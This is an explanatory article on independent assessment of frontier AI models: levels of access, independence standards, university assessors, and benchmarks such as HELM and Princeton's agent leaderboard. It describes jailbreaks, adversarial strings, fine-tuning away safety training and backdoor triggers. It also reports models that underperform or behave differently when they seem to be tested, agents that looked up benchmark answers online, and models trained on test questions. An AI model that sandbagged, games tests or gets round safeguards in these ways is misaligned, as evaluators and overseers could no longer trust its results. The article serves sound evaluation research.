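# University researchers as independent assessors of frontier AI

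## What an independent assessment of an AI model requires

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them, and each controls who may use its models and on what terms. These developers also do most of the safety testing and choose how much of it to publish. Third-party assessment means testing or review by a body that neither built the model nor belongs to its developer. Non-profit organisations, consultancies, government institutes and universities all do this work. People who propose a check on the companies often suggest university researchers, because a university does not answer to a developer. How much any outside assessor can find out depends on how much access it has to the system and on who sets the terms.

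### What assessors examine, and how

An assessor may examine a model, a product or a company. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. To make a product such as ChatGPT, the developer adds standing instructions, tools such as web search, and filters, which are separate programs that block some requests and some answers. Findings about the model do not automatically hold for the product. A model that readily explains how to break into a server may be part of a product whose filters stop nearly every such answer. A model may also cause no harm in a chat window but do damage once a customer gives it full access to an email account. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who works on evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that every widening of scope,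 from a model to a system to several AI systems acting together, adds more sources of variance to the result.

Assessing the company means examining how it trains, safeguards and oversees its models, and whether it follows its own safety rules. Assessors rely more on documents and interviews for this than on prompting the models. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing evaluation resources cover both how an organisation builds and deploys an AI system and the outcomes the system produces.

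People use the terms for this work loosely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can run it on any model and compare the scores. Red teaming is an attempt to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail or do harm. It has no fixed questions, and a good red-teamer adapts to each answer. Evaluation is the broad term for any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and one evaluation may include both a benchmark and red teaming. An audit is an assessment against stated criteria that ends in a formal conclusion that others can rely on.

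A benchmark for biological weapons risk might consist of several hundred multiple-choice questions on virology, and a red team might spend two weeks trying to get the model to produce a laboratory protocol. An evaluator would combine these results with others to judge whether the model gives a novice real help. An auditor would decide whether to certify that the developer kept a published promise, such as not selling any model above a certain score without a given safeguard.

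Benchmark scores are the easiest of these results to overinterpret. In a discussion that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote up, participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, and gave performance on public benchmarks as their example.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, draws on ISAE 3000, an international standard for engagements in which a professional vouches for someone else's claims. The standard separates five roles. One party is responsible for the thing under review, another measures it against the criteria, another commissions the work, a practitioner gives an independent opinion, and the intended users rely on that opinion. The developer of an AI model may fill the first three roles, but someone else must give the opinion.

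Little AI work meets that description yet. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "audit" more loosely, to mean structured evaluations that look for risks and check models against specific desiderata. They reported that no norms for conducting AI audits had been widely adopted as of January 2024. Evaluators told NPR in autumn 2026 that there was still no standard for how they work with the companies or what their reports must include.

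### Who does the assessing

When Casper and colleagues wrote, developers did most of the evaluation of closed and unreleased models in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, acknowledged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that self-assessment has one advantage, because insiders can access all the relevant material. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, described the drawback in a keynote featured in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves."

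A developer can also hire an outside assessor. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), holds that third parties can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum recommends such assessments "where appropriate", so unless a law requires one, the developer decides whether to have one. The assessor also signs an agreement with the company it will assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assemblymember who has worked on the state's bills about AI auditors, called this a possible conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

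An outsider with no contract has no obligation to favour the company, but has only the access that any customer has and must follow the company's terms of use or risk the consequences. The people with the most access therefore tend to have the least freedom to report what they find, unless a contract or a law gives an outsider both the access and the freedom.

### How far in the assessor can see

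Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the assessor inspect the model's weights and internal computations and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples the assessor chooses. The paper also introduces the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the model's training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

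Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot usefully help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and an assessor suspects that it can. If the ability doesn't show in ordinary use, the developer may be right, or the model may have the ability without showing it. A filter may block the answers, or training may have taught the model to refuse. Somebody may have planted a backdoor, so that the model answers only when a request contains a secret trigger. The model may also perform worse when the input looks like a test.

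Through the public interface, an assessor can run question sets, write prompts meant to get round the model's refusals (jailbreaks), and have a program generate such prompts by the thousand. A single success proves that the safeguards can fail, but a failed attempt proves very little, since every explanation on the list remains possible. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Outsiders have still achieved a lot with this level of access. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, came from researchers who developed an attack on an open model, whose weights they could inspect, and then tried it on the closed one.

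An interface without safety filters shows the model's own answers. Casper and colleagues list being unable to study filters separately from the rest of the system as a defect of black-box testing. An assessor with access to both the filtered and unfiltered versions can send the same thousand requests to each and measure what the filters contribute. If the virus protocol appears once the filters are off, the developer's claim about the model is false, and the public's safety depends on the filters. If the model still refuses, the filters are not the explanation, and the other explanations on the list remain possible. Grey-box information, such as word probabilities, helps a little here. It lets the assessor see whether a change of wording makes a compliant answer more likely, even while the model still refuses, and continue rewording the request in that direction.

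Fine-tuning targets the model's refusals directly. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers undid almost all of a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. For the virus question, the assessor would train a copy of the model to comply with other kinds of forbidden requests, then ask about viruses. The training examples must contain no virology, so that correct answers show an ability the model already had rather than one the assessor has just taught it. A negative result is stronger evidence than one obtained through the interface, provided the fine-tuning was competent. Developers may need weeks or months to find the right code and settings, and an outsider without them may have done the job badly. The result also matters in practice, because customers can fine-tune a model wherever its developer sells that service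 or publishes the weights.

An assessor with access to a model's weights and internal computations can study more than its written answers. Some methods use gradients, which measure how far each small change to an input would move the output towards a chosen target. A program can use the gradients to find a string of text that gets the model to give an answer it would otherwise withhold. These strings often look like gibberish, so a human red-teamer would rarely find one. A related method changes the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, instead of the text. According to Casper and colleagues, this can make backdoors and other rare failures easier to find.

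Researchers can also read the activations by training a probe, a small classifier that detects one piece of information in them. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. An assessor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the model did not pander. It is better evidence if a probe cannot tell from the activations whether the user professed to be conservative or liberal, since the model then seems to have nothing to base the pandering on. Similarly, the assessor in the virus case could check whether the activations differ between correct and subtly wrong steps of a protocol. A clear difference would count against the developer, though a model may encode a fact without being able to use it. Finding no difference would be some evidence, but not proof, that the knowledge is absent. Casper and colleagues call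 these methods imperfect, and when they wrote, the thorough accounts of how a network reaches its answers covered only simple tasks.

With access to training data and internal documents, an assessor could search the data for virology papers, check whether the developer removed them, look for poisoned examples that would plant a backdoor, read the company's own test results, and compare the model before and after safety training. Two dataset studies that Casper and colleagues cite found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training sets. An assessor who has only the documents cannot run even a simple test set, so this kind of access complements the others rather than ranking above them.

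The hardest explanation to rule out is that a model behaves as it does because it recognises that it is being tested. Concern about this has grown since 2024. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching. If he is right, every method that relies on behaviour, including fine-tuning, loses some of its value, and the case for examining models' internals gets stronger, even though the tools for doing so are immature.

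*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, such as querying a model through its public interface, is the minimum an informative audit needs. It yields concrete evidence about the specific system under review, works whatever the model's internal design, and shows the behaviour that users will encounter. It also carries less risk than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an assessor needs more, but the virus example suggests that queries can be enough to prove a danger exists, while supporting a claim that it does not exist requires deeper access.

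Developers have a serious reason to hesitate before giving assessors access to a model's weights, because a leak would expose trade secrets and could put a dangerous model in anyone's hands. Casper and colleagues think this risk is manageable. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let assessors run any white-box analysis through an interface. Some outputs would let a clever user reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to rule on disputed requests. Alternatively, assessors can work on site in a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's roughly 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors handle comparable secrets under confidentiality clauses and statutory rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a bigger leak risk than assessors, because rival developers keep recruiting them. These safeguards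 don't remove the commercial motive for restricting outsiders' access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### What makes an assessor independent

An AI developer's employee can have deep access to a model but very little independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation in three parts, as the basis for PAAI, a framework for analysing who controls the resources behind an evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must have the means to run and repeat the tests. Their institution must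 also last long enough to keep assessing models as they change.

Adan and colleagues treat all three as necessary, and an assessor can easily have one without another. A researcher may be able to publish anything but rely on free credits that the provider can withdraw next month. A well-equipped team may work under a contract that restricts its methods or findings. Their opening case is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and are co-authors of the report. But the tests ran on another institute's platform, and no public record shows that the Kenyan team ran a model itself or could have repeated the exercise alone. A lack of continuity is harder to notice. All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined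 ran on time-limited grants, credits or coordination windows that close when the project ends.

The developer's part in this definition is a negative one, an absence of undue influence, and that is hard for a reader to check from outside. The most specific attempt to make it checkable is AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations. It applies to a single evaluation at a time. As Adan and colleagues summarise the conditions, the evaluator needs sufficient technical access, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally a view of its internals. The evaluator also needs resources, namely enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time for thorough work. Analytic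 autonomy is a further condition: the evaluator, and not the developer, decides the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. Finally the evaluator has to be open about its methods, so that readers can judge the findings. (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a comparable reporting standard for the model reports that disclose evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities.)

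AEF-1 also bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest with the help of a checklist. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* set similar terms for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's.

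Adoption is voluntary, and the standard does not require developers to grant the conditions. Its effect so far has been to make shortfalls visible. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, assessed OpenAI's Astra model before its release in 2026 and filled in the AEF-1 disclosure. According to NPR, the standard says that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. OpenAI agreed to five, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, and in the end it got four. The disclosure is useful because it lets readers know to treat the result as a quick look, but it did not give SecureBio more time.

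The checklist's conflict-of-interest clauses have gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman compares them with the policies of scientific journals. The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The rule against control covers the developer under assessment but not its rivals, although a rival's shareholding would have to be disclosed. The hardest of Bak-Coleman's cases to write a rule for is the evaluator who softens a report in the hope of being invited back, because no question about current ties would reveal it. Bak-Coleman is a hostile reader and picks the least flattering cases, but the wording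 he quotes does leave the gap in the employment question.

Adan and colleagues object instead that AEF-1 starts from an evaluator who already has access and then checks whether that access was good enough. Most of the organisations that drafted such standards already had the necessary infrastructure. The standard therefore offers little to an assessor who cannot get access. Their cases are African, but any university laboratory that tests models on a developer's free credits is in a similar position. Even if it writes its own questions and publishes its own findings, the developer can end the work by letting the credits lapse.

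## Why universities are proposed as assessors, and how far the case holds

Proposals for outside scrutiny of AI repeatedly turn to universities, even though a laboratory that tests models on a developer's free credits is in a weak position. Part of the reason is the number of researchers universities have. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urged the US Congress to use the thousands of researchers at American universities who are eager to stress-test AI systems, because company safety teams are too small to cover everything a general-purpose model might do. Most of the argument concerns academic freedom, because these numbers would not help much if professors were no freer than company employees.

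### The argument from academic freedom

Pieced together from its usual parts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Senior academics hold secure posts. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for serious cause, and an unwelcome finding is not one.
2. Academics have a duty to publish, and their careers depend on it.
3. A university has no client to keep. It doesn't live by selling assessments, so a harsh one costs it no future business.
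4. A university employs virologists, lawyers, psychologists and statisticians as well as computer scientists, and frontier models raise questions for all of them.
5. Courts, legislators and the public give an academic finding more credence than a company's own.

If all these arguments held, an academic's finding would be more likely than a company's to be honest, to reach the public and to be taken seriously, but some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

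Job security matters because companies do punish employees for unwelcome findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI can learn from audits in other industries, reports that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. A university could not easily do that to a tenured professor, but doctoral students and researchers on short contracts, who do much of the testing, have no such protection. Tenure also does not protect a professor's access to the model.

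Academics are rewarded for publishing, but journals and conferences mostly favour new results. The first demonstration that a model leaks personal data is publishable. Repeating the test on later versions is routine work that is harder to publish, although the public needs it. Raji and colleagues raise this problem with policies that open company data only to academics. Such policies may steer scarce effort towards academic novelty and away from the needs of other communities. To show why repetition matters, they cite Facebook, which had indicated that it would stop discriminating against minority users in its job and housing adverts. It took recurring audits to reveal that it had not.

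Raji and colleagues collect evidence from several industries that auditors go easier on companies that choose and pay them, so an assessor with nothing to sell has an advantage. Universities as institutions mostly have nothing to sell to AI companies, but their individual laboratories are often less independent. Klyman and colleagues concede that laboratories with direct connections to the companies under assessment do much of the current academic work on AI safety, and that less connected researchers may be unwilling to risk breaking a company's terms of service. The academics best placed to assess a company therefore often have a relationship with it that they could lose.

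A university's range of expertise is hard to match, but an expert in virology does not necessarily know how to audit consistently. Raji and colleagues report a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and more consistent. Few academics have had such training, but the trial suggests that they could learn to audit consistently.

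Secure facilities are a harder problem. Most university departments are open, share computers and take in new students every year, so a developer has good reason not to send its model weights there. Some universities do run restricted-data rooms and high-containment biology laboratories, so the obstacle is partly money. An assessor can also work through an interface while the developer keeps the weights, and Raji and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already tests face recognition models this way.

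A company can misuse another organization's good reputation to support its own claims. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, cited a methodology of the American Civil Liberties Union when it claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups". At the time, it faced legal action in several jurisdictions over how it had obtained its face data. A company could use a university's name in the same way, so readers would still need to know what the university had tested and on what terms.

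### Testing facial analysis programs from outside

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold them as online services, so the researchers needed only a customer's access. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one existing set of test faces and 86 per cent of another, so the researchers assembled their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and typical skin tones differ sharply between the African and Nordic countries. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels on a six-point scale, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker".

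The programs' overall error rates looked respectable, at 6.3 per cent for Microsoft, 10.0 for Face++ and 12.1 for IBM. But when the researchers split the results by skin type and sex, they found higher error rates for some groups.

| Error rate, spring 2017 (%) | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
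| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately checked the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern was the same, with Microsoft's program misclassifying 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

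The researchers sent the companies the paper, without company names, in December 2017 and published the names in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the services again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk to 1.5 points at Microsoft and 3.6 at Face++, but at IBM it had only halved, from 34.4 to 16.7.

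The follow-up also covered two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5 per cent. Neither made a mistake on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that naming companies had an effect but does not prove it, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. The named companies may also have tuned their programs to portraits of this kind. IBM's own version of the test gives a good reason to have someone other than the vendor measure error rates. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97, but it had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99 per cent confident.

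Only part of this applies to frontier models. Each program gave one of two answers and the researchers knew the right one, so a customer account and 1,270 photographs were enough to establish a flaw. A language model's answers are open-ended and vary with the wording of the prompt, and people may disagree about which of them are errors. The flaw also seems to have been fairly easy to fix. IBM and Microsoft pointed to better training data, and neither had to give up anything customers valued. The case is good evidence that a small team with ordinary access can find a harm that companies have overlooked and embarrass them into fixing it, but no evidence that such a team could check a developer's claim that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon.

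The study's timeline supports the complaint that academics are slow. About nine months passed between the tests and the publication of the companies' names, partly because the researchers deliberately gave the companies notice. A developer may well replace a frontier model in that time. The study is also an imperfect example of university independence. Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, but Gebru is listed at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies tested. Microsoft had the lowest overall error rate, though it still drew criticism, and Gebru's affiliation appears on the paper's first page.

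### What developers report and what outsiders report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared developers' evaluations with those of outsiders across the field. They collected 186 reports that developers published with a model's release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Annotators scored the reports in seven categories: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little on the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. When two people independently scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85 per cent of the time.

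Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. The difference is large, but the scoring exaggerates it. Every release report was scored in every category and got a zero where it reported nothing, whereas outsiders' work appears to have been scored only in the categories it addressed. Half of the release reports contained nothing on sensitive content, and two-thirds contained nothing on bias. By a rough calculation from the paper's tables, developers who did report averaged about 1.8 on sensitive content and 2.1 on bias. Much of the gap therefore comes from developers not reporting at all, which is still a serious finding about them, but a different one from careless reporting.

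The selection of sources also favoured the outsiders, since Reuel and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed work from their main search for outside papers. They scored how much detail a report gave and did not judge whether the evaluation was sound. They left out reports that UK AISI and the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research write in cooperation with developers, because those cover other risks, such as biosecurity. The study also did not separate universities from other outsiders, so it supports outside assessment in general more than assessment by academics. Universities build models too, and the release reports for the eight models from academic groups scored only about 0.2 points higher than industry's. This suggests that whether assessors built the model matters more than whether they are academics.

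Outsiders also study some topics far more than others. The dataset has 1,388 outside results on sensitive content, 162 on privacy, 154 on environmental costs and none on the labour of data workers. Outsiders study American models most, followed by Chinese ones. This pattern resembles the bias towards fashionable questions that critics of academic assessment complain about, but it is partly due to lack of access. Outsiders cannot count a company's data labellers or measure its electricity use. Developers could supply those figures, but they have reported environmental costs in less detail since late 2023. One developer's employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

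### How other assessors compare

Like a university, a non-profit evaluator has a public purpose and is often free to publish, but its staff have no tenure and it may depend on one grant after another. Its advantage is that evaluation is its only work. SecureBio could produce at least a quick look at OpenAI's Astra model in four days, whereas a university group that first had to hire staff or obtain ethical approval might not have started by then. Non-profits also don't need to seek novelty, so they can run the same test on each new model for as long as their funders will pay.

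Commercial firms are better placed than universities to provide trained auditors and secure premises and to meet deadlines, but their clients can restrict what they examine and how the results are released. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation of just one assessment and included no independent evaluation of HireVue's data or models. HireVue also controlled how the results reached the public and required readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A university that accepted such a contract would face the same restrictions.

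Government institutes can have secure facilities and be given legal powers that no professor has, but they may still miss the important question. NIST had tested gender classification programs before Buolamwini and Gebru did, using country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of the ten locations it used was in Africa or the Caribbean. After their study appeared, NIST examined 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false matches were between 10 and 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Two researchers had identified a problem that a government agency could then investigate across an industry. Finding such problems seems a more realistic role for universities than replacing the other assessors.

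### An audit system with room for outsiders

Raji and colleagues work out what such a division of labour would require. They compare thirteen audit schemes from other fields, including organic food labelling, company accounts and nursing homes, on five points: how the scheme selects targets and sets the scope, how independent the auditor is, what access and protection the auditor has, what training and standards apply, and what happens after the audit. Every scheme gives auditors some access to confidential information. In every third-party scheme where the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor needs accreditation. Outside assessors of AI usually had neither confidential access nor accreditation, and Raji and colleagues note that people do not conventionally count the work of academics, journalists and non-profits as audits.

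Their proposed system starts with a national register where anyone could report harm from an algorithm, so that auditors know where to look. Auditors would then answer precise questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of US housing law, rather than vague ones like "Is there bias?" An oversight board would vet auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest, and the board or another central body could choose the auditor or pay from a common fund. The oversight board is modelled on the one the United States created to supervise company auditors after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts had overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

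Raji and colleagues call outside auditors' lack of access the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing. They suggest interfaces like NIST's, open to auditors whom the board has vetted. They argue that outside auditors who keep to professional standards also need protection from legal threats. An auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose accreditation. Summaries of all results would go into a database, available to the public or to vetted applicants, so that a company could not hide a bad report. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a state licence, because the evidence that licensing improves quality is mixed and it tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. They would accredit law firms, journalists and public interest groups as well as academics.

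The evidence for all this comes from other industries, mainly in the United States. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that it is selective and that the parts may work only in combination. Access, for example, may help only if the auditor is also independent. The board would also set the expected scope and standards of audits. This would make academics' work more consistent and easier to rely on, but it could limit their freedom to choose the question, which was a large part of the reason for asking them. For example, if the agreed scope didn't include splitting results by skin type, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, a researcher who wanted to do so might have to go back to using an ordinary customer account.

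## Testing released models in public: university benchmarks

Researchers can also use ordinary customer accounts to put the same questions to many models and publish the scores side by side. Groups at Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley have each built a public leaderboard this way. No developer has to approve the results. But a leaderboard needs money, constant upkeep and questions the models haven't already seen, and university teams have struggled with all three.

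### How HELM tests a model

In 2022, anyone comparing two language models often could not find a test that had been run on both. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found, for example, that the papers introducing Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common. The project, called HELM, was based at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and ran the same tests on 30 models from 12 organisations. Before then, the average model had results on 17.9 per cent of HELM's core scenarios, even counting tests by other researchers. HELM raised that to 96.0 per cent, and technical faults account for the remaining gap.

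HELM had 42 scenarios, 16 of them core. Each scenario pairs a task people might want a model to do, such as summarising English news articles, with a list of test inputs and reference answers. The team first mapped the tasks, subject areas and languages it would ideally cover and then chose what was feasible, so readers can see what is missing. The biggest gap was in languages other than English.

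The team tried to measure seven things on the core scenarios. Two were accuracy and calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To test robustness and fairness, the team altered the inputs, for instance by adding typing errors or changing the dialect, and scored the answers again. Bias and toxicity concern the text a model writes, and efficiency concerns the time and computing it uses. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. Accuracy alone can mislead, as it did with Microsoft and Nvidia's largest model, which scored 72.6 per cent on questions about stories, the third-best result, but only 38.9 per cent once the team had altered the inputs.

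Every model got the same prompts, usually with five solved examples before the question. The team ran each test three times with different examples, because the choice of examples can change the score. Developers don't always compare models with the same prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Google advertised its Gemini Ultra model with a score of 90.04 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Google had used an elaborate prompting method and compared the result with a GPT-4 score from the ordinary five-example prompt. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra got 83.7 per cent.

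Identical prompts aren't perfectly fair either, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. In one scenario, Meta's OPT model had to choose the right ending for short passages. It scored 79.1 per cent when each ending came in a separate prompt and 30.2 per cent, close to guessing, when one prompt listed all the endings as multiple choice. A low HELM score can therefore mean the model performs poorly with HELM's prompt format.

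Such problems are common, and readers can look for them because HELM publishes every prompt and answer. While building a later edition, *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) noticed that the official scoring script for a set of graduate-level science questions missed answers that a model had put in bold or followed with a stray number, so they rewrote the script. An outsider without the raw answers would have seen only a lower score.

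The first edition of HELM took 4,939 runs and about 17.4 million queries. The queries to paid models would have cost $38,001 at commercial prices, and the open models took about 19,500 hours to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The companies behind the paid models donated the credits, so the first edition depended on the goodwill of developers whose models it was ranking.

### How the ranking works

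HELM's headline ranking used the mean win rate. A model's win rate in a scenario is the share of the other models it beats, and the mean win rate averages those shares over all scenarios. Suppose models A, B and C take a reading test and a maths test. In reading, A comes first, C second and B third. In maths, B comes first, A second and C third. A's mean win rate is (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 and B's is (0 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.5, so A leads.

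Now a company enters two mediocre models, D and E. Both score below B in reading and between B and A in maths. The win rates of A and B change even though nobody retests either model.

| Model | Reading score | Maths score | Win rate, A to C only | Win rate with D added | Win rate with D and E added | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 52 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 67 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 65 |
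| C | 70 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 55 |
| D | 50 | 60 | – | 0.33 | 0.50 | 55 |
| E | 48 | 58 | – | – | 0.25 | 53 |

Adding D ties A and B, and adding E puts B ahead. B gets its first wins in reading, against the new models, while A now loses to three models in maths instead of one. Reversing the order takes two new models when there are only two scenarios, but one can be enough when there are 16.

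This happens with real data too. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, analysed HELM's results for 37 models and found that removing one low-ranked model could change which model came first. They also simulated other, equally reasonable selections of scenarios and found that a different model would quite likely have come first. In their view, "discussing the top model is pointless" at HELM's level of precision. The broader ranking was much more stable and stayed nearly the same with a tenth of the questions, so HELM could have saved most of its computing costs. Perlitz and colleagues work at IBM, which has its own language models, but anyone can check the analysis because HELM's data are public. HELM later adopted their procedure, which requires less computation.

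Xu and colleagues dropped the mean win rate in 2025 because it depends on which models are compared and because tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. They replaced it with the mean score, the average of a model's results after each is rescaled from 0 to 1. In the table, A's mean score stays at 67 whichever other models are included. A weakness of the mean score is that scenarios with widely varying scores have more influence on the ranking. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first of 22 models with 0.679, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Other models beat Gemini in four of the five scenarios, and its lead came mainly from competition mathematics.

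By then HELM had become a family of leaderboards. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a smaller general edition, and Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists offshoots for medicine, images and audio.

### Princeton's tests of AI agents

HELM mostly tests single answers. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser, so testing one is slower and more can go wrong. Its performance also depends on its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control program built around the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project based at Princeton University, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, science and customer service. Its software runs hundreds of virtual computers in parallel, which cuts testing time from weeks to hours, and records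 the cost of each attempt. The team made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000.

The choice of scaffold greatly affected cost. On one web benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for more reasoning did not improve a model's performance over less or no reasoning, and sometimes made it worse.

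The team also had a language model search the agents' logs for suspicious behaviour, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases an agent had found the answers to a benchmark online instead of doing the task. Other agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. An ordinary benchmark gives that mistake the same zero as declining to answer, although the mistake is worse for a customer. From the logs, the team also discovered that a scaffold it had used, taken from the official repository of one customer-service benchmark, contained real test questions among its examples. Kapoor and colleagues threw out the results after paying for them.

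These figures are for 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer agents may behave quite differently. The method should remain useful for longer than the scores. Kapoor and colleagues published all the logs, so others can search them for behaviour that the team didn't think to look for.

### Why benchmark scores lose their value

If a test's questions leak into a model's training data, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Outsiders can rarely rule out this problem, called contamination, because most developers don't disclose their training data. Liang and colleagues flagged the cases that developers had admitted and conceded that they knew little about the rest. HELM's openness makes the problem worse because anyone can download its questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models that were deliberately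 trained on the test questions of all ten scenarios in HELM Lite.

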